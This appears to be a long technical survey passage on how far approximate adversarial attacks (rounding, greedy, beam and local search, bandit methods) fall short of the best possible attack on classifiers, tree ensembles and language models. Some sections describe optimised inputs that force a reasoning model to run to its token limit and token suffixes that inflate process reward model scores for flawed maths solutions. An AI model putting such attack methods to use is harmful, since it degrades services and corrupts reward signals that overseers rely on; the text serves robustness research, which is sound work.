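The sum is a poor substitute for a count of edits. Because the draws are independent, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that nothing changes. Limiting it to 0.4, the largest value in their training experiments, means that the original input must be drawn at least 67 percent of the time. In the toy problem, the expected score could then be at most 0.67 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.95, or about 0.38, although a real attack with two edits reaches 0.70. Any attack that changes a position with certainty has an infinite sum, so this version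 excludes every successful deterministic attack, and even its global optimum may understate what an attacker can do.

In practice, the algorithm penalises exceeding the limit instead of forbidding it, and it tries several limits. It counts a success only when a sampled input fools the model within the true budget. If the sampled inputs consist of whole values, these successes are real even if the search is weak.

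### Which errors go which way

The global optimum of a relaxation is an upper bound on the best real attack's score, so it can prove robustness, as it did for the toy problem at budget 1. Rounding gives a lower bound if the rounded input obeys all the rules and the attacker scores it again with the actual model, because the best real attack scores at least as high.

| Result of the search | Relation to the best real attack |
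|---|---|
| Global optimum of a relaxation | Equal or too high |
| Valid rounded input, scored again | Equal or too low |
| Local optimum of a relaxation, not rounded | Can be too high or too low |
| Linear estimate | Can be too high or too low |

Gradient ascent on a neural network normally ends at a local optimum, and it doesn't show whether that optimum is global. The score there may be too high because the solution is a mixture, or too low because the search missed something better. In the two-word example, the mixture scored 1 when the true maximum was 0, and in the altered toy problem, the search stopped at 0.35 when the true maximum was 0.70. Without rounding, such a score can't show whether an attack exists.

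### Rounding the pixels of an image

Even images are discrete once they are saved. Each colour value in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, but networks usually read these values as fractions of a fixed range, and most attacks adjust the fractions. To save the result, the attacker has to round each value to the nearest whole level, which changes it by at most 1/510 of the range, a far smaller change than swapping one word for another.

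Rounding can undo many attacks. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) measured the success rates of 20 published tools before and after rounding. Fourteen lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half.

| Tool | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| C&W-L2 | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Bandits | 94% | 11% |
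| ZOO | 58% | 6% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| MIPVerify | 42% | 0% |

The tools attacked different models with different settings, so the table can't be used to rank them. C&W-L2 and DeepFool look for the smallest change that alters the label. Their images probably end up just past the point where the label changes, so a slight shift can change the label back. BIM loses nothing because it moves each pixel by whole levels from the start. FGSM's default step size of 0.3 corresponds to 76.5 levels, and its small loss disappeared when the step was set to 76 levels.

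MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver, searches exactly for attacks but lets pixel values vary continuously. It found attacks on 42 of 100 images, and none still worked after rounding to whole-number pixels. If the solver finished its search on the other 58 images, it also ruled out every whole-number attack on them, so the upper bound on the share of vulnerable images is 42 percent. The lower bound is 0 percent because no rounded attack worked, though other whole-number attacks on the 42 images might.

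### From free vectors back to tokens

The distances are larger with text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, looked for an input that keeps a language model reasoning until it reaches its token limit. They placed a single vector in front of a maths question and optimised it without requiring it to be the embedding of any token. On 50 questions, the model reached the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2 percent without the vector.

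An attacker who can only type text needs an actual token. Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimised vector with that of the nearest token in the vocabulary, and the attack stopped working. The loss, which the optimisation had reduced, returned to roughly its value before training.

They then tested how far a vector could shift before the attack failed. They trained two successful vectors from different random starts and measured the loss at points on the line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so small shifts did little to weaken the attack. But when they replaced each point with its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends, because the nearest tokens were too far away.

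One possible fix is to train a vector that tolerates larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the vector at each training step. Training still succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times that of the entries in the model's token vectors, but the token nearest to the trained vector still failed. A vector that tolerates random noise doesn't necessarily tolerate the particular shift that turns it into a token.

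Another approach is to project during the search, to keep the vector close to the vocabulary. Every 300 steps, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector with its nearest token and resumed training from there. The loss jumped after each replacement, fell again, and jumped just as high the next time. The search kept returning to regions without useful tokens. Using other distance measures or reducing the number of dimensions before projecting didn't help. With ten vectors instead of one, training recovered faster after each projection, but the jumps remained large. They finally altered the model itself, overwriting a chosen token's vector with the optimised one. That requires access to the model's parameters and is no longer an attack on the input alone.

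These failures don't prove that no token has the desired effect. With a single position, an attacker could find out for certain, for any given set of questions, by testing every token in the vocabulary, but ten positions allow too many combinations to test them all.

CaFA's rounding of categorical fields has a similar weakness, because a search that repeatedly rounds to the nearest valid point can cycle through the same points or end at a poor one.

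### Annealing towards real choices

Annealing gradually steers the optimisation away from mixtures, which avoids a sudden jump to a single word at the end. One way to do this is to penalise *entropy*, which measures how widely the weights are spread and is 0 only when one word has all the weight.

Annealing produces a valid input but doesn't guarantee a good one. In the example with a peak at z = 0.5, the best mixture gives the word at +1 three quarters of the weight. As the penalty grows, it shifts the remaining weight to that word. The search therefore ends at +1, which scores 0.2, and misses the word at −1, which scores 0.6.

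The search can also get stuck. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compute weights for FinBERT's vocabulary of 30,522 word pieces by applying softmax to a list of adjustable numbers. When the number for the original piece is 20 and the others are 0, the original has a weight of 0.99994 and the gradient almost vanishes. They had to lower the 20 to 10 to measure how accurate the linear estimate was. This reduced the original piece's weight to only 0.42, so the starting point was already far from a real sentence. An annealed search has the same problem near the end rather than at the start, because the gradient can change its choices less as it gets closer to real words.

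Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied annealing to process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. They added k tokens to flawed solutions to try to raise the reward. On one such model, Skywork-1.5B, a single freely optimised vector raised the average reward substantially. To obtain real tokens, they used Gumbel-softmax at temperature 1 and increased the weight of the entropy penalty a thousandfold over 1,000 steps.

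| Added tokens | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

On Skywork-1.5B, one real token barely raised the reward, but 100 real tokens raised it close to the maximum of 1. Restricting an attack to real tokens can therefore weaken it a lot when the attacker controls one position, but much less when the attacker controls many.

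The Qwen results are harder to interpret because every search ended with a lower reward than the solutions had received without any added tokens. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this model resists optimisation. They suggest this is because its reward is the score of the weakest step, so raising one step's score may lower another's. The figures are equally consistent with a search that failed to find good tokens. On Skywork-7B, adding one token also gave a lower reward than adding none. Checking the whole vocabulary would distinguish a robust model from a weak search when only one token is added. The figures for 50 or 100 tokens are only lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve on the eight solutions in the experiment.

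### Drawing many samples

The attacker can also draw many inputs at random from the optimised probabilities, rather than rounding once, and keep any that succeed. Xu and colleagues draw 100 for each limit on changes.

How much repeated draws help depends on the probability that each one gives a successful input. If it is 1 percent, 100 draws find at least one success about 63 percent of the time. If it is 0.1 percent, the figure is less than 10 percent. If the search has settled in the wrong region, the probability may be practically zero. Xu and colleagues inspected the optimised probabilities for several fields and found that one value usually dominated. They consider this an advantage, since it takes fewer draws to find the most probable input. It also means that most draws repeat nearly the same input, so they can't make up for a poor local optimum.

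Their comparisons show that the method is fast, but not how close it comes to the best attack. On intrusion-detection records with 20 fields and 1,103 possible values, the method succeeded on 80.5 percent of inputs at budget 2 and took about 14 seconds on average. A search that tried every combination of values in the fields that seemed most influential succeeded on 81.2 percent and took 2,028 seconds.

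That slower search is not exact either, because it ignores the remaining fields. On news articles with a budget of 1, it succeeded on 41.2 percent of inputs, while PCAA succeeded on 46.3 percent. A complete search would succeed at least as often as any other method with the same budget, so the slower search must have missed some attacks. Matching its success rate therefore does not show that PCAA finds every attack.

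### Counting records that cannot exist

All these repairs aim to return a valid input, but some evaluations skip this step and count invalid inputs as successes. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested the consequences on a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions from records with two numerical and two categorical fields. The attacks came from research on images and didn't use gradients, but they treated the one-hot columns as ordinary numbers, as a continuous relaxation does.

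The HopSkipJump attack changed the model's prediction on 81.8 percent of 1,000 records, but in the altered records, columns that should contain only 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739. Silva and colleagues repaired the records by setting the largest column of each categorical field to 1 and the others to 0. After the repair, HopSkipJump's success rate fell to 42.9 percent, and the success rate of a second attack, Boundary Attack, fell from 68.8 to 9.4 percent.

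A third attack, A2PM, which keeps categorical values valid as it changes them, succeeded on 89.2 percent of the records. HopSkipJump could use both valid and invalid records, yet it missed successful valid ones for at least 74 of the 1,000. Its 81.8 percent was therefore too low, although it had looked like an overestimate. This can happen when a search neither stays within the valid records nor finds the global optimum.

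Silva and colleagues propose giving unrealistic successes less weight, which lowers HopSkipJump's success rate from 81.8 percent to 0.12 percent. They also combine several such measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The model scores 73 ("robust") against the strongest unrepaired attacks, but 13 ("not robust") against the strongest attacks once A2PM and the repaired versions are included. They warn that the model scored 73 because the attacks were unsuitable, not because it is safe.

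## How close to the best attack do greedy and other discrete searches come?

A discrete search scores only valid inputs, so the attack it finds, like a rounded solution, can be weaker than the best attack but never stronger. How much weaker it is depends on which inputs the search tries.

The simplest method is *greedy search*. The attacker tries every possible edit, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats this from the new input until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. In the toy problem at budget 2, edit 1 gives 0.35 and the other two give 0.15 each, so the attacker makes edit 1. Adding edit 2 or edit 3 then gives 0.40 and uses up the budget. The attacker never tries edits 2 and 3 together, which would give 0.70, because each alone scores lower than edit 1. A third edit would raise the score to 0.95, so someone using greedy search to measure the smallest successful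 attack would report three edits when two are enough.

Greedy search is popular because it takes little compute. In the text of 100 words with 10 substitutes each, the attacker scores 1,000 texts in the first round and 10 fewer in each later round, since it doesn't return to a changed word. Five changes take 4,900 scores, compared with about 7.5 trillion for a full search.

### Diminishing returns

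Greedy search fails on the toy problem because edits 2 and 3 are worth more together than separately. A score is *submodular* if this never happens, so that an edit adds no more to a larger set of edits than to a smaller set inside it. Write f(A) for the score after the edits in A. If A lies inside B and edit e is in neither, then

f(A + e) − f(A) ≥ f(B + e) − f(B).

The toy score breaks this rule, because edit 3 adds 0.05 to the original input but 0.55 after edit 2.

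The malware detector from the set cover argument gives an example that obeys the rule. Suppose it runs 100 checks and the attacker's score is the share of them that the program satisfies. Adding a call gains nothing on checks the program already satisfies, so returns diminish. Suppose also that call A satisfies checks 1 to 50, call B satisfies checks 51 to 100, and call C satisfies 52 checks, 26 from each half. If the attacker can add two calls, the best attack adds A and B and scores 1.00. Greedy search adds C first. Adding A or B then satisfies only 24 more checks, so the final score is 0.76.

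It could not have done much worse. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if a score is submodular and never falls when an edit is added, greedy search with m edits achieves at least

1 − (1 − 1/m)^m

of the best possible gain. To see why, suppose the search is currently a distance d below the best attack's score. Adding all m edits of the best attack would close that gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least d, so at least one of them gains d/m or more. The greedy choice is at least as good, so each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the gap. The guarantee is 75 percent for two edits and 67 percent for five, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, as the budget grows.

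Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for choosing m sets to cover as many elements as possible can guarantee a fixed share greater than 1 − 1/e of the best result. The malware example is this problem, with calls as sets and checks as elements. A ReLU network with one unit per check can compute the score in the same way as the clause networks, so the limit applies even to attacks on simple networks. It concerns budgets that grow with the problem, since an attacker limited to two edits can try every pair.

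### A high score is not always a success

Suppose the original input scores 0, the best attack scores 0.75, and success requires 0.5. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach only 0.632 × 0.75 = 0.47, which may leave the label unchanged. The guarantee applies to the gain above the starting score, so if the input starts at 0.10, greedy search is guaranteed to reach 0.10 + 0.632 × 0.65 = 0.51, which is enough to succeed. In general, greedy search is guaranteed to succeed only when the best attack scores well above the threshold.

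The guarantee also gives an upper bound on the best attack. If the score is submodular and never negative, and greedy search ends below 0.316, then the best attack scores below 0.316/0.632 = 0.5, which certifies that no attack reaches the 0.5 threshold. For an input that starts at 0.10, the cutoff rises from 0.316 to 0.353. If greedy search ends between the cutoff and the threshold, the bound can't tell us whether a better attack would succeed.

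This certificate is guaranteed to hold only if the score is submodular. The score in the toy problem is not submodular, and greedy search gains 0.30 at budget 2. Applying the 75 percent guarantee anyway would put the best gain at no more than 0.40, and so the best score at no more than 0.50, but the best attack scores 0.70.

Greedy search uses only the order of the scores, but even a valid guarantee for it depends on their scale. Suppose we relabel the toy problem's scores as follows.

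| Edits made | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| all three | 0.95 | 1.6 |

The order is the same, so the search makes the same edits, but the new score is submodular. Edit 3, for example, now raises the score by 1.0 when applied to the original input, by 0.5 after edit 2, and by 0.2 after edits 1 and 2. With a budget of two edits, greedy search reaches 1.4 out of a possible 1.5, or 93 percent, but still misses the only successful attack because the threshold now lies between 1.4 and 1.5.

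### Which networks have diminishing returns?

Lei and colleagues set out to prove that two kinds of text classifier are submodular. The first is a simplified convolutional network. In each small window of text, each filter computes a weighted sum of the word vectors and applies a function such as ReLU. The network keeps each filter's largest result over all windows and adds these up using a second set of weights. The theorem leaves out the final softmax and assumes that windows don't overlap, the second set of weights has no negative entries, and no substitute lowers any filter's sum.

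These conditions are not enough. Suppose a single filter adds the values of the two words in each window, and a text has the windows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The output is the larger sum, which is 1. Changing either word in the first window from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 1, but changing both raises it to 2, so the second change raises the output more after the first than it would alone. The example meets every condition of the theorem. The error in the proof sketch is treating the maximum of several sums as always submodular.

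The claim holds if each window contains one word and each word has one substitute. A filter's output is then the largest value of any single word, so an edit that would raise the output from 1 to 3 adds only 1 if another edit has already raised it to 2. But such a network can't recognise a phrase, and the convolutional network that Lei and colleagues attacked has windows of three words.

Their second theorem, on recurrent networks with a single hidden unit, is sound. The network's memory is one number h, which it updates at each word by the rule

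new h = φ(w h + contribution of the word + constant).

The output is a positive multiple of the last h. The weight w must be positive, and the function φ must never decrease and be concave, so that it flattens as its input grows. An edit therefore adds less when other edits have already raised the total.

ReLU is not concave, and the other common choices, sigmoid and tanh, are concave only for positive inputs. A second hidden unit can also make the result fail, because the output layer can subtract one flattening curve from another, producing increasing returns. The recurrent network in the experiments has gates and 512 hidden units. Orsini and colleagues report a similar restriction in earlier work on categorical data, which established that greedy search performs well only for classifiers without negative parameters. They call this restriction unrealistic.

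### When a word has several substitutes

The search in the theorem also differs from the one attackers run. Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the best score an attacker can reach by changing any of the words in the set S. With 10 substitutes per word, computing this for five words can require scoring 11^5 = 161,051 texts. An ordinary greedy search instead fixes each word's substitute as soon as it changes that word.

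This commitment lowers the guarantee to one half. Suppose word 1 has two substitutes, which score 0.41 and 0.40 alone, and word 2 has one, which scores 0.40. The 0.41 substitute exploits the same weakness as the substitute for word 2, so together they still score 0.41. The 0.40 substitute for word 1 exploits a different weakness, so it scores 0.80 together with the substitute for word 2. Greedy search takes the 0.41 substitute first. The substitute for word 2 then adds nothing, so the search ends with 51 percent of the best score, even though returns diminish throughout. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) claims the 63 percent guarantee for greedy search in this setting, but this example shows that the guarantee doesn't hold.

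### How far do real models depart from submodularity?

The *submodularity ratio* γ, which Das and Kempe introduced in 2011, extends the guarantee to scores that are only roughly submodular. For a set of edits already made and a group of further edits no larger than the budget, the ratio compares two quantities: the total of the gains that the further edits would bring if each were added to that set separately, and the gain they bring together. γ is the smallest value of the first divided by the second, over all such sets and groups. It is 1 for a submodular score and lower when some edits reinforce each other.

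In the toy problem, edits 2 and 3 gain 0.05 each separately and 0.60 together, so γ = 0.10/0.60 = 1/6. The earlier proof still works, except that the best next edit closes at least γ/m of the gap instead of 1/m, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ). For γ = 1/6, this is about 15 percent of the best gain, or 0.09. The guarantee is nearly useless here, because greedy search gains 0.30 and edit 1 alone gains 0.25. If two edits did nothing by themselves, γ would be 0 and the guarantee would disappear. This loss is unavoidable on some problems, because no fast attack can guarantee any fixed share of the best score on every clause network.

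Multiplying the score by a constant leaves γ unchanged, since every gain is multiplied by the same factor. Any formula that estimates γ from the shape of a model must also be unaffected by this scaling. It can use the ratio between two measures of curvature, but not one of them alone, because doubling the score would double that measure and change the supposed guarantee. A nonlinear change of scale does change γ, which is 1/6 for the original toy score and 1 for the relabelled one, although greedy search finds the same attack on both.

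Computing γ exactly requires comparing every starting set with every group of further edits, which is more work than trying every attack. But a single pair of edits can show that γ is below 1. Liu and colleagues found such a pair for a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One word swap raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.92 millionths when made alone and by 4.77 millionths when made after another swap.

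The starting probability was about 24 millionths, and at that level a probability grows almost exponentially with the log odds. Edits whose effects on the log odds add up would therefore show increasing returns in the probability. But the violation remains in log odds, where the swap adds 0.113 alone and 0.165 after the other one, so the two swaps do reinforce each other. For this pair, the fraction in the definition of γ is 0.74 in probabilities and 0.80 in log odds. If no other combination were worse, greedy search would still be guaranteed at least 52 percent of the best gain in probability and 55 percent of the best gain in log odds.

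Liu and colleagues then tested 300 texts, 100 each on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT. The score was submodular for only one text, on the recurrent network. This is weaker evidence against greedy search than it sounds, because a text fails the test if it has even one tiny violation, and the count does not measure how large the violations were.

The test may also have been too strict. In their proofs, Liu and colleagues give a score of 0 to any combination that uses two substitutes for the same word. Adding a second substitute for a word to a text that scores 0.3 therefore lowers the score by 0.3, while adding it to a combination that already has two substitutes for that word changes nothing. This counts as a violation whatever the model, so if the test used the same convention, every text in which some word has three possible substitutes would fail. The BERT example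 doesn't have this problem because its combinations use at most one substitute per word.

### Searches that keep more options open

*Beam search* keeps the b best inputs after each round instead of one. At width 2, the toy search keeps edit 1 and, say, edit 2 after the first round. In the second round it adds edit 3 to edit 2 and finds the 0.70 attack. But for five changes to the 100-word text, a beam of width 8 needs about 32,000 scores, compared with 4,900 for greedy search.

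The *local search* of Liu and colleagues keeps one input but can revise earlier decisions. At each step it adds an edit, undoes one, or swaps one for another, whichever improves the score most, and it stops when no such change improves the score. In the toy problem at budget 2, it first makes edits 1 and 2, like greedy search, then swaps edit 1 for edit 3 and reaches 0.70.

Both methods can fail after a small change to the problem. Suppose there is a fourth edit that always adds 0.06. Local search now makes edits 1 and 4 and reaches 0.41. It stops there because every exchange lowers the score. A beam of width 2 keeps edits 1 and 4 after the first round and discards both halves of the winning pair. A beam of width 3 would succeed, but with ten such edits, even a beam of width 8 would fail. These searches generally find combinations whose parts score fairly well on their own or that are one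 exchange away from a good attack.

If a score is submodular and never falls when an edit is added, any result that no such step improves has at least half the best possible score. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for scores that aren't submodular. It subtracts a penalty equal to the worst departure from diminishing returns, multiplied by a number that grows quickly with the size of the problem. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, and two five-edit attacks that share no edits, the multiplier can be 970. A departure of 0.001 would then subtract 0.97 from a score that can't exceed 1. The bound can be informative for a short text with few substitutes, and they report one sentence for which it came close to 0.5.

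*Forward stepwise greedy search*, which Bao and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Wang, Ebrahimi and others, can also revise earlier decisions. It keeps a pool of fields and tests each new field together with every subset of the pool. In the toy problem, the pool contains edits 1 and 2 after two rounds. If a third round is allowed, with each tested combination limited to two edits, the search tests edit 3 with edit 2 and finds the best attack. However, the number of subsets doubles with every field added to the pool, so a pool of 20 fields has more than a million subsets.

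Orsini and colleagues offer two cheaper versions in AdvCat. One tests only a random selection of the remaining fields in each round. The other treats the choice of field as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines with unknown payouts. Each field receives the value

average reward so far + √(α log t / 2T),

where t is the number of rounds so far, T is the number of times the attacker has chosen this field, and α sets how adventurous the search is. The reward is the probability of the likeliest wrong label after the change. The second term is large for fields that the attacker has rarely tried, so the search occasionally returns to them. Unlike the usual version of the method, this one counts a reward of 0 for every round in which the attacker chose another field. The average of a neglected field therefore keeps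 falling, which works against the second term.

FEAT, an attack by Bao and colleagues, uses gradients to select the most influential fields and then runs a bandit search among them. After a number of rounds equal to a third of the budget, it ranks the fields again. Bao and colleagues report that FEAT takes between a tenth and a third as long as competing attacks and changes fewer fields. Its running time grows linearly with the number of changes, while that of forward stepwise search grows geometrically.

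The theory behind bandit methods fits attacks poorly. It assumes that each machine's average payout stays the same, but every edit can change the rewards of the others. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and give experimental evidence, not a proof, that the rewards of the selected fields are fairly stable for a few rounds. Rewards should also be stable when edits hardly interact, and greedy search does well in that case too. In the toy problem, FEAT would try each edit once, make edit 1 because it has the highest reward, and end at 0.40.

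### Success rates and queries

Many published comparisons of search methods don't isolate the effect of the search. Lei and colleagues report that their attack reduced a fake-news detector's accuracy to 35.4 percent, while a greedy search with the same word substitutes left it at 70.5 percent. But their attack could also rewrite whole sentences. Because the perturbation sets differed, the result doesn't show that their search was better.

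*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) removed this problem by running every search on the same perturbation sets. The attacks targeted BERT and a recurrent network on long Yelp reviews, short film reviews and pairs of sentences, with three sources of substitutes. Besides greedy and beam search, the paper tested a variant that ranks the words once, by how much deleting each one changes the score, and then replaces them in that order. For five changes to the 100-word text, this ranking method needs only 150 scores.

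They also tested two methods that keep a population of 60 altered texts for up to 20 rounds. A *genetic algorithm* changes random words and combines the more successful texts. *Particle swarm optimisation* also makes random changes, but combines each text with its own best version so far and with the best text in the population. The table gives their results for BERT with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. A query is one text scored by the model, and the figures are averages over successful attacks.

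| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

On the Yelp reviews, particle swarm succeeded on 74.9 percent of texts, so at least that many are vulnerable. Greedy search missed successful attacks on at least 11.7 percent of texts, and found an attack on at most 84 percent of the vulnerable ones. On the film reviews, the success counts of the three best methods differ by two texts out of 500. They may have found an attack on nearly every vulnerable text. But all three use changes in the score to choose edits, so they could also have missed the same combinations of edits that have no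 effect individually.

Across all 15 combinations of model, data and substitutes, particle swarm's average success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the wide beam's. It used 6.3 times as many queries on average, excluding one case with a far higher ratio. Almost all of the advantage came from the Yelp reviews, where it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the shorter texts. The genetic algorithm beat the wide beam in only one of the 15 cases and used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

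The order in which the ranking method changes words can matter little. With WordNet synonyms on Yelp, a random order succeeded on 53.9 percent of texts, nearly the same as ranking by deletion. With substitutes from HowNet, another dictionary of word meanings, a random order succeeded on 72.3 percent and ranking by deletion on 91.9 percent. Even a random order can therefore look like a strong attack on one perturbation set and a weak one on another, against the same model.

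Liu and colleagues tested their local search on texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as failed if it changed more than a quarter of the words. On BERT and film reviews, greedy search succeeded on 91.2 percent of texts, local search on 94.2 percent and particle swarm on 94.8 percent. On pairs of sentences, greedy search succeeded on 75.8 percent and the other two on 76.4 percent, but greedy search needed 174 queries on average, compared with 233 for local search and 2,151 for particle swarm. In another test on BERT, ranking had a much lower success rate than local search (78.6 against 92.9 percent), though it used fewer queries (128 against 614).

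These models are so fragile that many attacks succeed, and a search doesn't have to find the best one. A 91 percent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well greedy search would perform on a model with few successful attacks, which is the case that matters when someone claims to have made a model robust.

Liu and colleagues retrained a classifier of film reviews on altered texts from a greedy search that ranks words by importance, then attacked it with both that search and a local search. Retraining lowered the greedy search's success rate from 82.8 to 75.4 percent and the local search's from 85.6 to 80.2 percent. The improvement in robustness was therefore about a quarter smaller when measured with local search, the stronger attack.

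## How much do approximate attacks miss when the true answer is known?

When one approximate attack beats another, we learn that the weaker one missed something, but not how much either missed. To measure that, we need the true answer, which we can get by running a solver until it finishes, scoring every allowed input, or building the problem around a known solution. In the toy problem, the table shows that the best attack at budget 2 reaches 0.70, while greedy search stops at 0.40. Researchers have made the same comparison on trained models, but mostly on small models or small perturbation sets.

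Some studies count the inputs on which an attack fails even though a successful change exists. Others have the attack look for the smallest change that alters the label, then divide the size of the change it finds by the true minimum, so a ratio of 1 means the attack found the minimum. Suppose a robustness test lets each pixel of an image change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack always finds changes twice as large as necessary. The attack then fails on every image whose smallest successful change is between 0.05 and 0.1, and the test wrongly counts these images as robust.

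### Tree ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote an exact attack on tree ensembles and a greedy one, which repeatedly changes whichever single pixel helps most until the label flips. They did not report how far the greedy attack falls short of the optimum. The choice of attack still matters for their main comparison, in which ordinary tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool. The smallest changes they report for those ensembles and for linear models are exact, but they had only approximate searches for the neural network and the support vector machine, so those two may be easier to fool than the results suggest.

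Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, measured how far approximate attacks fall short. Their model recognises handwritten digits, using 200 trees for each of the ten digits. They measured the size of a change by the largest shift in any pixel, and used a mixed-integer solver to find the true smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Attack | Size of change, relative to the minimum | Seconds per image |
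|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver | 1 | 375 |
| LT-Attack | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

If SignOPT were off by the same factor on every image, a test with a limit of 0.1 would pass images that can be misclassified after a change of only 0.0072.

HopSkipJump and SignOPT use only the labels that the model returns. They start from an image that the model labels wrongly and move along the boundary between the wrong and correct labels to get closer to the original image. In a tree ensemble, this boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at right angles, because each split in a tree compares one pixel with one threshold. Reaching a closer point often requires moving away from the original image first, so a search that accepts only improvements stops at a corner.

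Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh's LT-Attack describes an image by the leaf it reaches in each tree. At each step, it considers the images that reach a different leaf in just one tree and moves to the misclassified one closest to the original. It stops when no such step brings it closer.

They also ran the same greedy descent with different sets of allowed steps on 500 test examples from each of three datasets, this time measuring straight-line distance.

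| Allowed step | Digits | Clothing | Particle physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one feature | 0.229 | 0.181 | 0.011 |
| Change the leaf in one tree | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Move to any leaf of any tree, and let the other trees follow | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.008 |

On the digits, a search that changes one pixel at a time finds changes almost three times as large as the most flexible search does. An image may have to cross several thresholds together to reach a new leaf, and crossing only one may gain nothing, as with edits 2 and 3 in the toy problem. The flexible search does better but takes 2.37 seconds per digit, compared with 0.069. None of the three searches is exact, so the table gives only a lower bound on how much the one-pixel search misses.

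### Networks made of steps

A *binarized neural network* has weights of −1 or +1, and each hidden unit outputs −1 or +1 depending on the sign of its total input. These networks need little computing power, which makes them attractive for phones. Their output stays constant until a hidden unit switches sign, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Gradient attacks get around this by replacing each step with a ramp that passes values between −1 and 1 unchanged. The ramp can make a change look useful when it has no effect on the real unit's output. If a change raises a unit's total from −0.8 to −0.2, the ramp's output rises by 0.6, but the real unit still outputs −1.

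In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) compared a gradient attack with an exact mixed-integer program. They trained networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 units per layer, and attacked 100 test images of digits and 100 of clothing. The attacker could change each pixel by a small amount and tried to make the model choose the label it had ranked second.

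For a network with two layers of 100 units and a limit of 0.01 per pixel, the solver finished every case, in 27 seconds on average. With 200 units per layer, the average was 777 seconds. At larger limits, most runs reached the 30-minute cutoff, and the solver could return only the best attack it had found. On the small networks, where the optimal attack was known, the gradient attack was clearly weaker, and Khalil and colleagues conclude that such attacks are often far from optimal.

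More time would not have helped the gradient attack much, since it hardly improved after the first 30 seconds. A third method, IProp, overtook it a few seconds later and kept improving. IProp works backwards through the network. It first determines which outputs of the last hidden layer would favour the attacker's label, then solves a small integer program to find outputs of the previous layer that would produce them, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. Each program involves a single layer and takes a few seconds. On small networks, IProp came close to the exact success rate.

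IProp is still approximate, because the best outputs for one layer may be impossible to produce from the layer before it within the pixel limit. It therefore tries to correct only a few units at a time. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second gradient attack could raise its success rate considerably, so the gradients contained useful information even though following them alone led to poor attacks.

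### Small image networks with ReLU units

The smallest gaps come from ordinary ReLU networks. Marro and Lombardi, who also proved hardness theorems about these networks, tested how well approximate attacks estimate the distance to the nearest image with a different label. They ran seven attacks, including random noise, and kept the closest successful image. They got the true distance from MIPVerify, an exact solver. Bu and colleagues found that MIPVerify's attacks failed after rounding to whole pixel levels.

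The experiment covered 2,241 images of digits and 2,269 small colour photographs. For each dataset, it used three network designs, each trained in three ways, two of which aim to make the network robust. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The runs took about 45,000 core-hours, or about a month on a 64-core machine running continuously.

On average, the pooled attacks overestimated the distance by 4.09 percent for digits and 2.21 percent for photographs. A faster setting of the same attacks, which took about eight hours on one ordinary computer, overestimated it by 4.65 and 2.04 percent. If the attacks overestimated every distance by 4 percent, a test with a limit of 0.1 would misjudge only images whose true distance lies between 0.096 and 0.1. For about 80 percent of the digits and 98 percent of the photographs, the error was smaller than 1/255, which is one step in pixel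 value in an ordinary image file.

The errors also followed a regular pattern. A straight line fitted to the estimated distances explained about 99 percent of the variation in the true ones, so Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the estimates. The corrected distances are more accurate, but they are not certificates because the error for any single image may be unusually large.

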